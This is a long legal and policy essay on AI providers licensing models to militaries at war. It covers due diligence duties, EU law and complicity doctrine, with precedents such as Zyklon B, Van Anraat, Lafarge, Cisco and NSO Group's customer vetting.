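The OECD recommends that companies respect the standards of humanitarian law during armed conflict and carry out enhanced due diligence that covers violations of it. Humanitarian law permits attacks on military targets even when the attacker expects some civilian deaths, as long as these are not excessive in relation to the military advantage. Because a civilian death alone does not prove a violation, the provider needs to know how the customer verifies targets and estimates civilian harm.

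Some of the OECD's more general advice applies well to model licences. The OECD says companies should consider a product's foreseeable misuse as well as its intended use. In its chapter on science and innovation, it recommends that they include safeguards against harm when they license technology. The OECD also says that identifying and reducing risks before a sale may be particularly important when the seller will have little ability to monitor the product afterward. A provider that agrees to deliver a model to a network it cannot monitor should therefore do more checking before it signs than one that will host the model itself.

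### The export licence as a defence

According to the UN Working Group on Business and Human Rights' *Responsible business conduct in the arms sector*, some arms makers check for forced labour among their suppliers, but few examine what buyers do with the weapons. Many companies answer that their home government has already assessed the risk by approving the export. This position has some merit, because a government has intelligence services and embassies that a manufacturer lacks, and it is responsible for foreign policy.

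The Working Group replies that a company has this responsibility whether or not the government meets its own obligations. It also doubts that licensing is a reliable check. Governments want arms exports to support jobs and strengthen alliances, and courts often decline to review licensing decisions. A French appeals court, for example, held that such decisions were inseparable from foreign policy and so exempt from judicial review.

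Baydas (2025), in *Human Rights Due Diligence Within the Arms Industry*, points to the war in Yemen. The Pentagon administered at least $54.6 billion in military support to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates between 2015 and 2021, and sales continued after UN investigators found that some of the Saudi-led coalition's airstrikes might be war crimes. The continued sales are good evidence that government approval does not mean the risk is low. They don't show that the manufacturers would have judged the risk better, though the manufacturers could have read the same UN findings.

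Arms makers also object that they cannot find out how customers use their products. Baydas answers that long contracts for training, maintenance and upgrades keep the seller in touch with the buyer, and that the seller can write transparency requirements into the contract. This argument is persuasive for a fighter jet that needs the manufacturer's engineers for decades. It is less persuasive for a model that runs on a classified network without the provider's help, unless the provider has staff there or the customer comes back for fine-tuning.

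Another objection is that a careful company will lose business to a careless one. Baydas replies that due diligence reduces legal risk and attracts investors and employees. But investors' goodwill is unlikely to make up for losing a defence ministry that is the company's largest customer, so the objection supports a legal duty that applies to every competitor.

A few companies have gone further than their governments required. In early 2024 the Japanese trading company Itochu ended a memorandum of understanding with Elbit Systems, an Israeli arms maker, after the International Court of Justice ordered provisional measures against Israel. Itochu had made the agreement at the request of Japan's defence ministry. But a company loses less by cancelling a memorandum than by leaving a large contract halfway through, so the case is weak evidence of what a company would do with more at stake.

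### Who should decide which uses of AI are acceptable

AI providers face a similar argument when they sell to their own government. No export licence is involved, but officials can argue that a supplier should not forbid a use that the law permits.

Allison-Hope and Levine (2026), in *AI and the Dangerous Fiction of ‘All Lawful Use’*, reject this view but explain its appeal. Governments have legal duties to protect their citizens and are supposed to serve the public interest, while a company answers to its shareholders and perhaps a billionaire founder. Voters in a democracy can also remove a government whose rules they dislike, but not the chief executive of an AI company.

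Allison-Hope and Levine, both human rights consultants, give three reasons why lawfulness is not enough. National law may fall short of international human rights standards, and they cite Section 702 of the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, under which agencies collect many Americans' data without a warrant while monitoring foreigners abroad. A government may also signal that it will not follow its own law, or dismantle the offices that help it comply, as they say the Pentagon did with its centre for civilian protection. Finally, a company that accepts lawfulness as the standard in the United States will find it harder to resist the same demand from a more abusive government.

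The last reason is a prediction, and a provider could try to avoid the problem by judging each government on its record. The other two are stronger, particularly for military use. The democratic argument assumes that the people at risk can hold the government to account, but people in a foreign city under bombardment have no vote in the attacking country and usually no access to its courts.

The democratic argument is most convincing when a company wants to control operations, for example by switching off a model during a mission because the company disagrees with the policy. It is less convincing when a company declines to sell, or sells only for stated uses, because the government can then buy from someone else, build its own system or ask the legislature for a law.

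A company's own limits may still be arbitrary. Allison-Hope and Levine would base them on international human rights and humanitarian law, so that they depend less on a founder's personal ethics. That law does not settle every question, however. Campaigners are still calling for a treaty on autonomous weapons, as Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) notes, so a provider that refuses to supply such weapons must rely partly on its own judgement of whether they can be used lawfully.

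### What European law covers

A legal duty to carry out due diligence would reduce the competitive disadvantage that careful companies face. France's 2017 duty of vigilance law requires large companies to prevent serious harm from their activities and those of their subcontractors and suppliers, and people who suffer harm can sue. Baydas found no established precedent for using such laws against an arms company.

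The EU's Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive, adopted in 2024, was meant to create a similar duty across the Union. The EU postponed it in 2025 and narrowed it in early 2026. It will now apply from July 2029 to EU companies with more than 5,000 employees and over €1.5 billion in turnover, and to foreign companies with over €1.5 billion in turnover in the EU. The largest US providers may well exceed that threshold.

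The 2026 revision also removed Article 29(1), which had required member states to make companies civilly liable for breaches. Rühl (2026), in *The King is Dead, Long Live the King*, urges member states to do so anyway. National supervisory authorities will still enforce the directive and can impose penalties (Van den Berghe, Riccardi and colleagues, 2026, *Corporate Environmental and Climate Due Diligence and Reporting in the EU*). They may be cautious with American companies. García Esteban (2026), in *EU Trade Deals Must Uphold The Due Diligence Rules Europe Passed*, notes that the EU agreed in its Turnberry trade deal with the United States to ensure that the directive does not unduly restrict transatlantic trade.

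The directive has never covered what customers do with a product, which is its biggest gap for military AI. It covers a company's own operations and its suppliers, but after a sale it covers only distribution, transport and storage on the company's behalf. It excludes even distribution once a government has authorised the export of a weapon or a controlled dual-use item. Baydas describes this as an exclusion of the arms sector, which is slightly too broad, since an arms maker must still check its factories and suppliers. On exports, though, the EU has largely accepted the industry's argument that a licence is enough.

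The EU's AI Act does not fill this gap. Article 2(3) excludes AI systems supplied or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The Act still covers a system that a company sells for both military and civilian purposes, and a military system that police later use for ordinary law enforcement. A provider's commercial model also remains subject to the rules for general-purpose models. But if the provider makes a separate version only for armies, the Act does not regulate how they use it. EU legislators wrote in the preamble that public international law was the more appropriate framework for lethal force and military AI.

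### States' duty to regulate AI companies

Article 1 of the Geneva Conventions of 1949, known as common Article 1 because all four conventions contain it, commits states, but not companies, "to respect and to ensure respect" for the conventions. *The Role of the Private Sector in Ensuring Respect for IHL* (Zwanenburg, 2024) concludes that humanitarian law does not directly bind companies, though domestic law may, and that they have a moral obligation to help ensure respect for humanitarian law.

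The UN Working Group goes further, saying in its 2020 report that humanitarian law binds businesses, managers and staff whose activities are closely linked to an armed conflict, and that direct military support can be such a link even far from the battlefield. The disagreement matters mainly for the company as a legal entity, because on either view a court may be able to try an individual manager for complicity in war crimes.

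Roscini, in *Military AI and Common Article 1*, argues that Common Article 1 requires states to regulate the AI companies under their jurisdiction. A state must take reasonable measures to prevent foreseeable violations, but it does not have to guarantee that these companies never contribute to one. The measures Roscini lists include laws that make developers assess whether their systems can comply with humanitarian law, and procurement contracts that require testing, legal review and monitoring after deployment. Developers should also have to tell military users about a system's limitations. Before authorising an export, the state must assess whether the buyer is likely to use the system unlawfully.

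If Roscini is right, governments cannot treat the regulation of military AI as optional. They would still have a lot of freedom, because "reasonable measures" can mean many things. For example, a defence ministry might say that it monitors deployed models itself and does not need the supplier to do so. Lawyers disagree about whether common Article 1 obliges a state to influence foreign armies, but the duty to regulate companies at home does not depend on that dispute.

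### The example licence at signature, month 6 and month 9

Roscini's export assessment might never take place for the example licence if the provider is American, because an American provider probably needs no government licence to send the weights to an allied ministry. The provider may then be the only party to assess how the ministry is likely to use them.

Before signing a contract with a ministry at war, a supplier should have a human rights policy that senior management has approved and a written assessment of the ministry and the war. The assessment should cover the forces' past conduct, how they choose targets, and both planned uses and foreseeable misuse. The Global Network Initiative's *Human rights due diligence (HRDD) of tech infrastructure services in conflict settings* (2026), which reports on a closed meeting of technology companies and civil society experts, stresses the customer's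 human rights record because companies may be unable to see how governments use their services. The experts also recommend a right to end the contract if the government violates its terms or international law.

The contracts with the integrator and the ministry should contain that right, along with duties to keep logs and review them after a credible allegation. The provider also needs an exit plan. It then has to decide whether to sell at all for use on the ministry's classified network. If the ministry refuses to keep logs, the provider could offer a system limited to lower-risk work such as logistics, or decline the deal.

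The UN report in month 6 calls for a new assessment. According to the Global Network Initiative, companies can more easily investigate an allegation that names a product, a customer and a harm. Microsoft faced such an allegation about an Israeli military customer in 2025. The UN report is less specific because it does not establish what the model did. The provider should therefore ask the ministry, through the integrator if necessary, to preserve the logs and to say whether the unit used the system to prepare the strikes and who checked its output. The provider should also talk to the UN investigators and human rights groups.

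The provider should keep these questions, the replies and its conclusions in a dated file. Until it knows more, it should assume that its product may be linked to the strikes. It has to decide whether to continue as before, suspend new versions and technical support where the contract allows, or begin its exit. Because more people could die in the meantime, it should set the ministry a deadline of days or weeks rather than wait for the next annual review.

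In month 9, the provider should assess the renewal and the fine-tuning separately, and senior management needs to give a reasoned decision on each. The provider also needs the ministry's findings on the strikes and a record of what its own requests to the ministry have achieved since month 6.

The provider could reasonably renew the contract or leave. The OECD often prefers continued engagement if there is a realistic prospect of improvement. The ministry might also use the model to warn civilians or plan evacuations, which is another reason to renew. A short renewal could be defensible if the ministry has investigated the strikes and changed its procedures. If it has refused to answer for three months, the provider has little reason to expect improvement and should seriously consider leaving.

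Fine-tuning is harder to justify because it could improve the model for the unit in the UN report. If later strikes were unlawful and the improved model helped to prepare them, the provider would struggle to deny contributing to them. It should refuse at least until it has a credible account of the earlier strikes and a way to keep the improved model from that unit.

If the provider agrees to both requests without an answer, survivors or a human rights group could complain to a National Contact Point. Governments that adhere to the OECD guidelines maintain these offices to handle such cases. The office can offer mediation and, where national law allows, publish its view of whether the company followed the guidelines. It cannot order the provider to pay compensation or make the ministry open its logs.

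## When a supplier is complicit in its customer's crimes

Unlike a National Contact Point, a criminal court can imprison a supplier's managers and, in some countries, fine the company itself. The usual charge against a supplier is aiding and abetting, the form of complicity in which one person helps another commit a crime. A supplier can be guilty without wanting anyone to die, but prosecutors must prove more than that its product was used in the crime.

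### What prosecutors must prove

A supplier can aid and abet a crime only if somebody else, the principal, committed it. An unlawful strike is not always a war crime. If officers carelessly mistake a school for a barracks and strike it, their state may have broken international humanitarian law, but a court could well find that the officers lacked the intent a war crime requires. In that case the supplier cannot be complicit in a war crime. A court can convict the supplier without first convicting or identifying the principal, as long as the evidence shows that the crime happened.

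The supplier must also have given practical assistance, encouragement or moral support that had a substantial effect on the crime, under the test used by the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. Help can meet this test even if it came months earlier and from another continent, and even if the crime might have happened without it. Doing nothing counts only if the accused had a legal duty to act and was able to.

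In 2013 the tribunal's appeals judges briefly made contribution harder to prove. They acquitted Momčilo Perišić, a former chief of the Yugoslav army who had sent weapons and officers to Bosnian Serb forces, because he had not "specifically directed" this help toward crimes rather than the general war effort. A provider that licensed a model for all of a ministry's work could have made the same argument. The international court for Sierra Leone then rejected this requirement when it upheld the conviction of Charles Taylor, the former Liberian president, for helping rebels there. A different panel of the Yugoslav tribunal also rejected it in January 2014, so a supplier today probably could not rely on Perišić's acquittal.

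The last element is the supplier's state of mind, and here the main international courts use different words.

### Knowledge and purpose

Under the knowledge test, which the Yugoslavia tribunal took partly from trials after the Second World War, the accused must have known that his actions would assist the crime. He need not have wanted the crime or known when and where it would happen. The tribunal held that the accused meets this test if he was aware that one of several crimes would probably be committed and one of them was.

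The Rome Statute of 1998, the founding treaty of the International Criminal Court (ICC), is worded more narrowly, covering someone who helps "for the purpose of facilitating the commission of such a crime" (Article 25(3)(c)). On a strict reading, the supplier must want its help to make the crime easier, so an executive who wants only the sale is not guilty. A looser reading lets judges infer that purpose when someone keeps delivering in full knowledge of the consequences. The ICC has never tried a commercial supplier, so it has not had to decide which reading applies to one.

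ICC prosecutors can also use Article 25(3)(d), which covers intentional contributions to a crime by a group with a common purpose. The contributor only has to know that the group intends the crime. In 2014 the court convicted the Congolese militia leader Germain Katanga on this basis, partly for helping to arm the men who attacked a village. An army as a whole is unlikely to count as such a group, but one of its units might.

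Whether a court requires purpose or only knowledge often decides a supplier's case, because most suppliers act for money. During Sudan's civil war, the Canadian oil company Talisman Energy improved airstrips that military aircraft also used. Sudanese villagers sued it in New York for helping government forces to drive them off their land. In 2009 a US appeals court applied the purpose test and ruled for the company. The evidence might have shown that Talisman knew of the attacks, but not that it wanted them. Swedish prosecutors later charged executives of another oil company over the same war, under a law that does not require such a purpose. The cases are not directly comparable, because the facts differ and Talisman's was a civil case, but the villagers' evidence might have got them considerably further under a knowledge test.

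### Chemicals for Auschwitz and Iraq

In March 1946 a British military court in Hamburg tried Bruno Tesch, who owned a pest-control firm, along with his deputy, Karl Weinbacher, and a technician, Joachim Drosihn. The firm had supplied the SS with Zyklon B, a cyanide pesticide that the SS used to murder prisoners at Auschwitz. The camps also used it to kill lice, so the main question at trial was what the three men knew. A former bookkeeper testified that he had read a travel report in which Tesch described proposing the gas as a way to kill people. The defence answered that the quantities supplied were consistent with disinfection.

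The court convicted Tesch and Weinbacher, who were both hanged, and acquitted Drosihn. The court's legal adviser had told the judges that if Drosihn could neither influence nor prevent the deliveries, he would not be guilty, however much he knew. For an AI company, this suggests that the people who can approve or stop a supply are most at risk. However, an engineer who personally adapts a model for a criminal use would be in a worse position than Drosihn.

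Frans van Anraat, a Dutch trader, sold Saddam Hussein's government more than 1,000 tonnes of thiodiglycol in the 1980s. Van Anraat said he thought the chemical was for textile dyeing, a civilian use, but Iraq made mustard gas from it and dropped the gas on towns in Iran and Iraqi Kurdistan. Dutch judges found that he knew what Iraq wanted the chemical for. He also kept delivering it after Iraq's gas attacks became widely known. In 2005 a court in The Hague convicted him of complicity in war crimes but acquitted him of complicity in genocide, because prosecutors had not proved that he knew of any intent to destroy the Kurds as a group. He was sentenced to 15 years, which an appeals court raised to 17. The Dutch Supreme Court upheld the conviction in 2009 but cut the sentence by six months because the proceedings had lasted too long.

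Both products had an innocent use, but the men who sold them were still convicted. A court can infer a lot from a thousand tonnes of a chemical shipped to a country that is using poison gas. It can infer much less from a language model licence, because an army may order the same licence whether it plans to draft memos or pick targets.

### Oil in Sudan and cement in Syria

The Swedish case concerns Ian Lundin and Alex Schneiter, former chairman and chief executive of Lundin Oil, which explored for oil between 1999 and 2003 in what is now South Sudan. They did not supply weapons, but according to the indictment, as ThePrint reports, the company asked the government in Khartoum to secure a potential oilfield, knowing that this would mean seizing the area by force. The army and allied militias then committed war crimes against civilians. Prosecutors argue that the executives understood the army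 was fighting unlawfully, or were at least indifferent to it. Both men deny the charges.

Hearings in the longest trial in Swedish history ended on May 28, 2026. Arab News' *Swedish court to rule in December on oil execs accused in Sudan* (2026) reports that the prosecutor has asked for ten years in prison for Lundin and six for Schneiter. In October the court postponed its ruling from December 3, 2026 to February 17, 2027, according to Stockholms tingsrätt's *Judgment in the case concerning complicity in grave war crimes in Sudan* (2026). The court has therefore not yet decided whether asking an army for protection can amount to complicity in how the army provides it.

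France has gone further, but mostly with a different offence. On April 13, 2026, a Paris court convicted the cement maker Lafarge of financing terrorism and breaking sanctions. *Tough verdict against cement group Lafarge* (2026) reports that the company paid nearly €5.6 million to Islamic State and two other armed groups in 2013 and 2014 to keep a plant in northern Syria open. The defence said the groups had extorted the money. The judges replied that Lafarge could have closed the plant and had gained benefits from the arrangement, such as passes for its trucks. They sentenced the former chief executive, Bruno Lafont, to six years in prison and fined the company €1.125 million, the maximum for the terrorism offence. Lafarge and four former executives are jointly liable for a further fine of €4.57 million for the sanctions offence.

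Lafarge and all eight other defendants have appealed (Swissinfo, *Lafarge appeals conviction for financing terrorism*), so the verdict is not final. Lafont and another jailed executive left prison on May 27 to await the new trial (Global Cement, 2026). The court refused to let 190 former Syrian employees join the case as victims because it regards terrorist financing as an offence against the public interest that does not directly harm individuals.

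A separate French investigation of Lafarge for complicity was still open at the time of the April verdict. Eurojust's *National Jurisprudence summary* records that investigating judges charged the company in 2018 with complicity in crimes against humanity. An appeals court dismissed the charge the next year, reasoning that Lafarge had paid to keep a factory running and had not joined in Islamic State's criminal plan. The Court of Cassation overturned that ruling in its *Decision* (2021). The judges said in a statement, republished by the campaign site Mines and Communities, that knowingly paying millions to an organisation with an exclusively criminal purpose is enough for complicity, even if the payer is only pursuing its business.

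The French judges applied something close to the knowledge test and did not accept the commercial motive as an excuse. Their statement doesn't apply directly to a provider whose customer is a defence ministry, because Islamic State's purpose was, in the judges' words, exclusively criminal, so any large payment to it helped crime. A defence ministry also does lawful work, such as repairing bridges and paying pensions, so its supplier has to know something more specific to be complicit.

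### Surveillance systems for Libya, Egypt and China

The cases closest to AI concern surveillance. The French company Amesys sold Muammar Gaddafi's Libya a system that monitored the country's internet traffic. Its customer was the intelligence service under Abdullah Senussi, whom a French court had convicted in his absence in 1999 for the bombing of a French airliner. Libyans have told French investigators that the security services arrested and tortured them after reading their messages. FIDH, one of the human rights groups behind the complaints, says in *Surveillance and torture in Egypt and Libya* that a successor company, Nexa Technologies, later sold surveillance equipment to President Sisi's government in Egypt.

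In June 2021, investigating judges charged Philippe Vannier, the former head of Amesys, and three current and former Nexa executives with complicity in torture (Elzas, *French executives of Amesys and Nexa Technologies face torture charges*, 2021). They charged Nexa itself that October (News in 24, *French technology firm Nexa indicted for "complicity in torture and enforced disappearances"*, 2021). In November 2022, the Paris Court of Appeal upheld the charges against Amesys and its executives but cancelled those against two employees (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, *Amesys lawsuit re Libya*). Neither company appears to have stood trial by December 2026, more than a decade after the first complaint, and it is unclear from public reports whether the charges against Nexa still stand. A charge in France means that judges have found serious or consistent evidence, which is well short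 of a finding of guilt.

The American case against Cisco contained more detailed allegations. Members of Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China since 1999, sued the company in 2011. They said that Cisco had designed much of the "Golden Shield", a surveillance network that identified Falun Gong members by their patterns of internet use, and that its engineers in California kept upgrading it. Cisco allegedly promised in its marketing materials in China to serve the campaign against the movement, and called members "viruses" in internal files. If all this is true, Cisco knew what the system was for and designed it for that purpose. Cisco denies wrongdoing, and no court has tested the allegations at trial.

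The U.S. Supreme Court's *Cisco Systems, Inc., et al. v. Doe et al* (2026) ended the plaintiffs' main claims on June 23. The plaintiffs had relied on the Alien Tort Statute, a 1789 law that lets foreigners bring certain claims under international law in US courts. The justices held, by six votes to three, that only Congress can create new grounds for suing under that statute, so it imposes no liability for aiding abuses such as torture. The court also held that the Torture Victim Protection Act of 1991 does not cover people who merely aid torture. Justice Sonia Sotomayor pointed out in her dissent that Cisco had not disputed that international law recognises aiding and abetting. Cisco won because of limits on what US courts may do, and a court elsewhere could still find the same conduct criminal.

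In July, the military contractor CACI (2026) relied on the ruling when it asked an appeals court to overturn a judgment against the company over the abuse of detainees at Abu Ghraib prison in Iraq.

### Courts that can try companies

The ICC can try only natural persons, so it could prosecute a provider's chief executive but not the provider. Gauld notes in *Corporate Responsibility and Accountability in Armed Conflict* that the same was true of the Yugoslavia tribunal and the post-war courts, which dealt with companies only through their managers.

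Countries differ on whether a company can be convicted of a crime. French and Dutch courts can convict a company as well as its managers. In Sweden only a human being can commit a crime, but a court can fine a company or confiscate its profits. The claim against Lundin's company is therefore financial, although PAX describes the company as on trial alongside the two executives. Prosecutors want 2.4 billion kronor from Orrön Energy, the company's present-day successor, according to The Index Post's *The South Sudan Blood Oil Trial in Sweden Nears Its Judgment* (2026).

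American prosecutors can charge companies with federal crimes, and the War Crimes Act makes war crimes federal crimes. But prosecutors did not bring charges under that act until December 2023, when they charged four men fighting for Russia. It is hard to imagine them prosecuting an American company for helping the Pentagon or a close ally.

A foreign court may be more willing to hear such a case. In *Swedish court has jurisdiction to hear a case of alleged war crimes* (2022), the Supreme Court of Sweden allowed the trial of Schneiter, a Swiss citizen living in Switzerland, for acts in Sudan. An American executive could in principle face a similar case, but the United States would be unlikely to extradite them, so the practical risk might arise mainly when they travel.

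### Complicity between states

Governments can be complicit too, under different rules. In 2001 the UN's International Law Commission completed its Articles on State Responsibility. Under Article 16, a state that helps another state break international law is responsible if it knows the circumstances of the wrongful act and if the act would also be unlawful for the helping state. The articles are not a treaty, but the International Court of Justice treated Article 16 as binding customary law in 2007. The article does not mention intent, but the commission's commentary says the helping state must intend to facilitate the wrong. Lawyers still argue over whether knowledge is enough. A responsible state must stop and make reparation, but Article 16 carries no criminal penalties.

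Article 16 would affect a provider mainly through its government. If a state approves an export after reading a report of unlawful strikes, the approval may itself count as assistance by the state.

National judges are reluctant to rule on arms export decisions. In September 2024 the British government suspended about 30 arms export licences for Israel after finding a clear risk that Israel might use the equipment in serious violations of humanitarian law. It exempted F-35 fighter jet parts that go into a pool shared by all the countries that fly the jet. Ministers said they could not keep those parts from Israel without disrupting the whole fleet. Al-Haq, a Palestinian human rights group, challenged the exemption. The High Court in London dismissed the case on June 30, 2025, holding that the choice belonged to ministers who answer to Parliament. The judges did not decide whether Israel had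 violated humanitarian law.

A Dutch appeals court ordered a halt to exports of F-35 parts to Israel in February 2024. In October 2025 the Dutch Supreme Court ruled that assessing the risk was the government's job and gave it six weeks to do so. The final judgments in both the Netherlands and Britain therefore left the decision with the government, even though the British government had itself accepted that the risk existed.

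### The example licence, from signature to month 9

The provider in the example licence is unlikely to be complicit in any crime when it signs. It knows that the ministry is at war, but fighting a war is not in itself a crime. The provider's position would be different if the ministry's forces had a recent record of deliberate attacks on civilians and the ministry said it wanted the model to pick targets for the same commanders. Even then, the provider's purpose would probably be to make a sale, so a court applying the strict reading of the Rome Statute would acquit.

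The UN report in month 6 cannot make the signature criminal in retrospect, because liability depends on what the accused knew when giving the help. The report does not prove a principal crime either, because UN investigators commonly work to a standard of "reasonable grounds to believe", while a criminal conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt. Prosecutors would also have to show that the unit used the model for those strikes and that the model's output had a substantial effect on them.

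The provider can't switch off the copy on the ministry's network, so leaving it in place is probably not a criminal omission. Supplying the unit with a new version of the model or a week of technical support would be a new act, committed after receiving the report. A single report about past strikes does not prove knowledge of future ones, but it becomes stronger evidence if the strikes continue or the ministry refuses to say what it has changed.

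The two requests in month 9 carry different risks. Renewing the licence gives the ministry permission to keep using a model it already holds, which may be a small contribution unless the renewal includes new versions. Fine-tuning is practical help from the provider's engineers. If they train the model on the unit's targeting data, the contribution element will be fairly easy to prove for any later crime in which the unit relies on the fine-tuned model. The engineers would also learn from the data what the unit does.

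The fine-tuning could make the executives who approved it complicit only in later unlawful strikes, because it cannot have helped with earlier ones. If such a strike followed, a court using the knowledge test could convict them, provided they knew that such crimes would probably continue. Under the strict purpose test, they would probably still escape conviction. At the ICC, prosecutors might instead try to show that the unit's members shared a criminal purpose and that the executives knew it.

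### General-purpose models and human decisions

Providers can object that a language model is a general-purpose product, like electricity or a word processor. American law gives this objection some support. In Twitter v. Taamneh (2023), the US Supreme Court ruled unanimously that social media companies had not aided an Islamic State attack in Istanbul by giving the group the same access to their platforms as everyone else.

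The objection gets weaker as the supplier does more for one customer. Cisco allegedly designed its system around the group that the Chinese government was hunting, while Twitter did nothing special for Islamic State. A provider that sells a ministry the same model it sells everyone else is closer to Twitter's position. It moves toward Cisco's alleged position when it removes restrictions for the ministry, places engineers with it or tunes the model for its targeting staff.

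The supplier may also be several steps away from the crime, as Van Anraat was. His chemical went to a factory that made mustard gas, which the air force then dropped. Bechrakis (2026) argues in *Code of War* that the law of aiding and abetting was not developed for systems in which designers, contractors and commanders each shape a decision, though she thinks courts can adapt existing law. Proving complicity may be harder than fitting it into legal doctrine. Investigators can find traces of mustard gas in soil and in survivors' lungs, but a model's sentence in an intelligence summary leaves no trace outside the ministry's records, and the integrator's software may have rewritten it before anyone read it.

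Another defence is that a human officer, not the model, decided to fire, but aiding and abetting always means helping somebody else who decides. The officer's role does affect how much the model contributed. If analysts check each suggested target against other sources and reject most of them, the model may have had little effect on a given strike. If they approve a target every few seconds, its effect is probably substantial. Bechrakis argues that such systems determine the options from which a commander chooses.

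Removing the human from the decision to fire could reduce a supplier's risk of criminal liability. If an autonomous weapon misidentifies a bus and destroys it, and no one intended to attack civilians or knew that it would happen, there may be no principal with a guilty mind and so no crime for the supplier to aid. The commander who deployed the weapon might still be guilty if he knew that it could not tell buses from troop carriers. Otherwise the victims' families would have to rely on state responsibility or civil law.

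### Secrecy and wilful blindness

A provider can often truthfully say that it does not know what its customer does. The finding that Anthropic could not directly see how the Pentagon used Claude would help the company rebut any claim that it knew of a particular strike.

Under the doctrine of wilful blindness, a court can treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge. The US Supreme Court set out a widely used version in a 2011 patent case, Global-Tech v. SEB. The accused must believe that a fact is highly probable and take deliberate steps to avoid confirming it, so carelessness is not enough. Dutch courts can reach a similar result if the accused knowingly accepted a considerable chance of the crime, and Swedish courts can if the accused was indifferent to it. The position at the ICC is less certain, because the Rome Statute normally requires awareness that a consequence will occur in the ordinary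 course of events.

Agreeing to deliver a model to a classified network would rarely meet the American test. Governments have good reasons to keep military networks closed, and the provider may have no particular crime in mind when it signs the contract. A court might find the test met if emails showed that the provider had asked for a network without logs because it expected logs to show abuses.

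The same conduct looks worse after the UN report, because the provider now has a specific reason to suspect the unit. If its lawyers tell staff not to put questions to the ministry in writing, or its managers turn down a briefing on the strikes, prosecutors can point to a deliberate step to avoid knowing. If the provider asks the ministry and gets no answer, it hasn't avoided knowing, but it still has to decide what to infer from the silence. Continuing to tune the model anyway could be evidence that it accepted the risk.

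### Whether monitoring increases the risk

If a supplier can be convicted because of what it knew, closer monitoring could increase its legal risk. Suppose the ministry used a model that the provider hosts, and a filter flagged a series of requests to plan attacks on ambulances. Once a manager had read the alert, prosecutors would no longer need a UN report to prove what the provider knew. A cautious lawyer might well advise a client not to collect such records. The advice would not be absurd, because the provider could lose a good defence and gain nothing that its customer would pay for.

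But a provider that hosts a model can also refuse the next request or close the account, so the alert creates legal risk mainly for a provider that reads it and keeps serving the customer. If the attack took place before anyone read the alert, the provider did not know what it reported when it helped. A dated log can prove this, and may also show that the unit never used the model for the strike. Without logs, the provider has to rely on the ministry's account to show that it was not complicit.

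Refusing to monitor also does not keep a provider ignorant for long, because journalists and UN investigators publish what they find and customers brief their suppliers. Amesys and Cisco ended up in court over what they allegedly knew about their customers, and neither case depends on the supplier having read a user's queries. A provider without logs would still learn of the ambulances, but probably later and after more attacks.

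Knowledge is harder to prove in large companies, where a filter may produce thousands of alerts that nobody opens. Criminal liability generally depends on showing that a person knew, and nobody learns of a crime from an unread alert. In France, for example, a company is liable for what its governing bodies or representatives do on its behalf. Such rules favour a company whose engineers never pass bad news upward. The doctrine of wilful blindness only partly solves this, because prosecutors would have to show that managers suspected what the alerts contained and deliberately avoided reading them. A provider acting in good faith should name a person who must read serious alerts and give that person the power to suspend the service.

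Legislators could reduce a provider's incentive to avoid learning about its customers' crimes. They might give the provider some protection from prosecution if it monitors how customers use its models, promptly stops any help it is giving to a crime, and reports what it found. At present a provider has no such assurance. Even the commentary to the UN Guiding Principles, which encourages due diligence, warns companies not to assume that due diligence alone will clear them of complicity. Legislators might also make failure to keep agreed logs a separate offence.

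## NSO Group and the policing of spyware customers

NSO Group, an Israeli company founded in 2010, was selling software to security agencies under usage restrictions years before AI providers did. Its best-known product, Pegasus, is spyware that secretly infects a phone and copies its data, including messages that are encrypted in transit. Some infections don't require the owner to click on anything. NSO published detailed accounts of how it chose and policed its customers, and forensic researchers and a US court have since tested some of its claims.

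NSO Group reported 60 customers in 40 countries in its *Transparency and Responsibility Report* (2021). Just over half were intelligence agencies, 38% were law enforcement bodies and 11% were military.

### Export licences, vetting and contracts

NSO needs a licence from Israel's defence ministry to export Pegasus. The company said the ministry made its own human rights assessment of each customer and had refused quite a few applications. But a lawyer at the digital rights group Access Now, quoted in The Record's *Spyware maker is hijacking diplomatic efforts to limit commercial hacking*, said Israel had approved sales to Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates, Azerbaijan, Serbia and Rwanda. Those approvals support the UN Working Group's doubts about treating an export licence as proof that a customer is safe.

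NSO adopted a human rights policy in September 2019 and a due diligence procedure in April 2020. Its compliance staff gave each country a score of up to 100, based on outside indices of factors such as press freedom and corruption. They then graded the proposed deal by product, type of agency and length of contract. NSO normally refused to sell to countries that scored below 20, a threshold it raised to 25 in 2021. It also kept a list of more than 55 countries it would never sell to. A committee of the board could veto the riskiest deals.

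NSO said it refused about 15% of potential new Pegasus deals on human rights grounds between May 2020 and April 2021. NSO Group's *Transparency and Responsibility Report* (2023) puts the share since 2021 at about 10% of deals, but roughly 35% by value. If these figures are right, the vetting cost NSO substantial revenue. Outsiders can't easily check them, because NSO keeps the names of customers and rejected buyers confidential.

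NSO's contracts allowed customers to use Pegasus only for the lawful prevention and investigation of serious crime and terrorism. If NSO's definitions of these crimes conflicted with the customer's national law, NSO's definitions applied. Customers also had to get an independent authority's written approval for surveillance, and they promised not to target people for their political opinions or for defending human rights. A customer could therefore break the contract while obeying its own law, which would be impossible under a contract that permits any lawful use.

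### How NSO investigated complaints

NSO said that only its customers operated Pegasus and that it could not see whom they were targeting. It therefore relied on complaints to learn of possible misuse. Its staff first checked whether the accused agency was a customer and had access to Pegasus at the time. If the allegation seemed credible, they asked the agency to explain its legal basis and provide records. Pegasus logged each operator's actions, including which phones they targeted, and NSO said customers could not alter or delete the log.

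The provider in the example licence would want a log like this after the UN report, but NSO needed the customer's permission to read the log. In 2021 the company said that a customer's refusal to cooperate "shall lead to immediate suspension". By 2023 it said only that a refusal "can result in" suspension. The contract excerpts NSO published require customers to disclose relevant documents but do not mention the logs.

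In 2020 NSO received 12 reports of misuse, all but one from outside the company. It fully investigated five, which led it to cut off one customer and impose extra safeguards in two other cases. Two investigations were still open when it published the figures. From January 2021 to December 2023 it received 39 reports, opened 19 investigations and suspended or terminated six customers, which cost it $57 million in revenue. The Jerusalem Post reported that from 2016 to the start of that period, NSO had cut off five customers and lost $100 million.

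NSO Group described the later figures as a significant reduction in reports of misuse, but 39 reports in three years averages 13 a year, slightly more than in 2020. The company had also said in 2021 that allegations of misuse amounted to less than 0.5% of the instances in which customers used Pegasus. That percentage is a poor guide to how often misuse occurred, because most people with spyware on their phones never find out and so can't complain. Six customers is also a large number for a company that had 60 in 2021.

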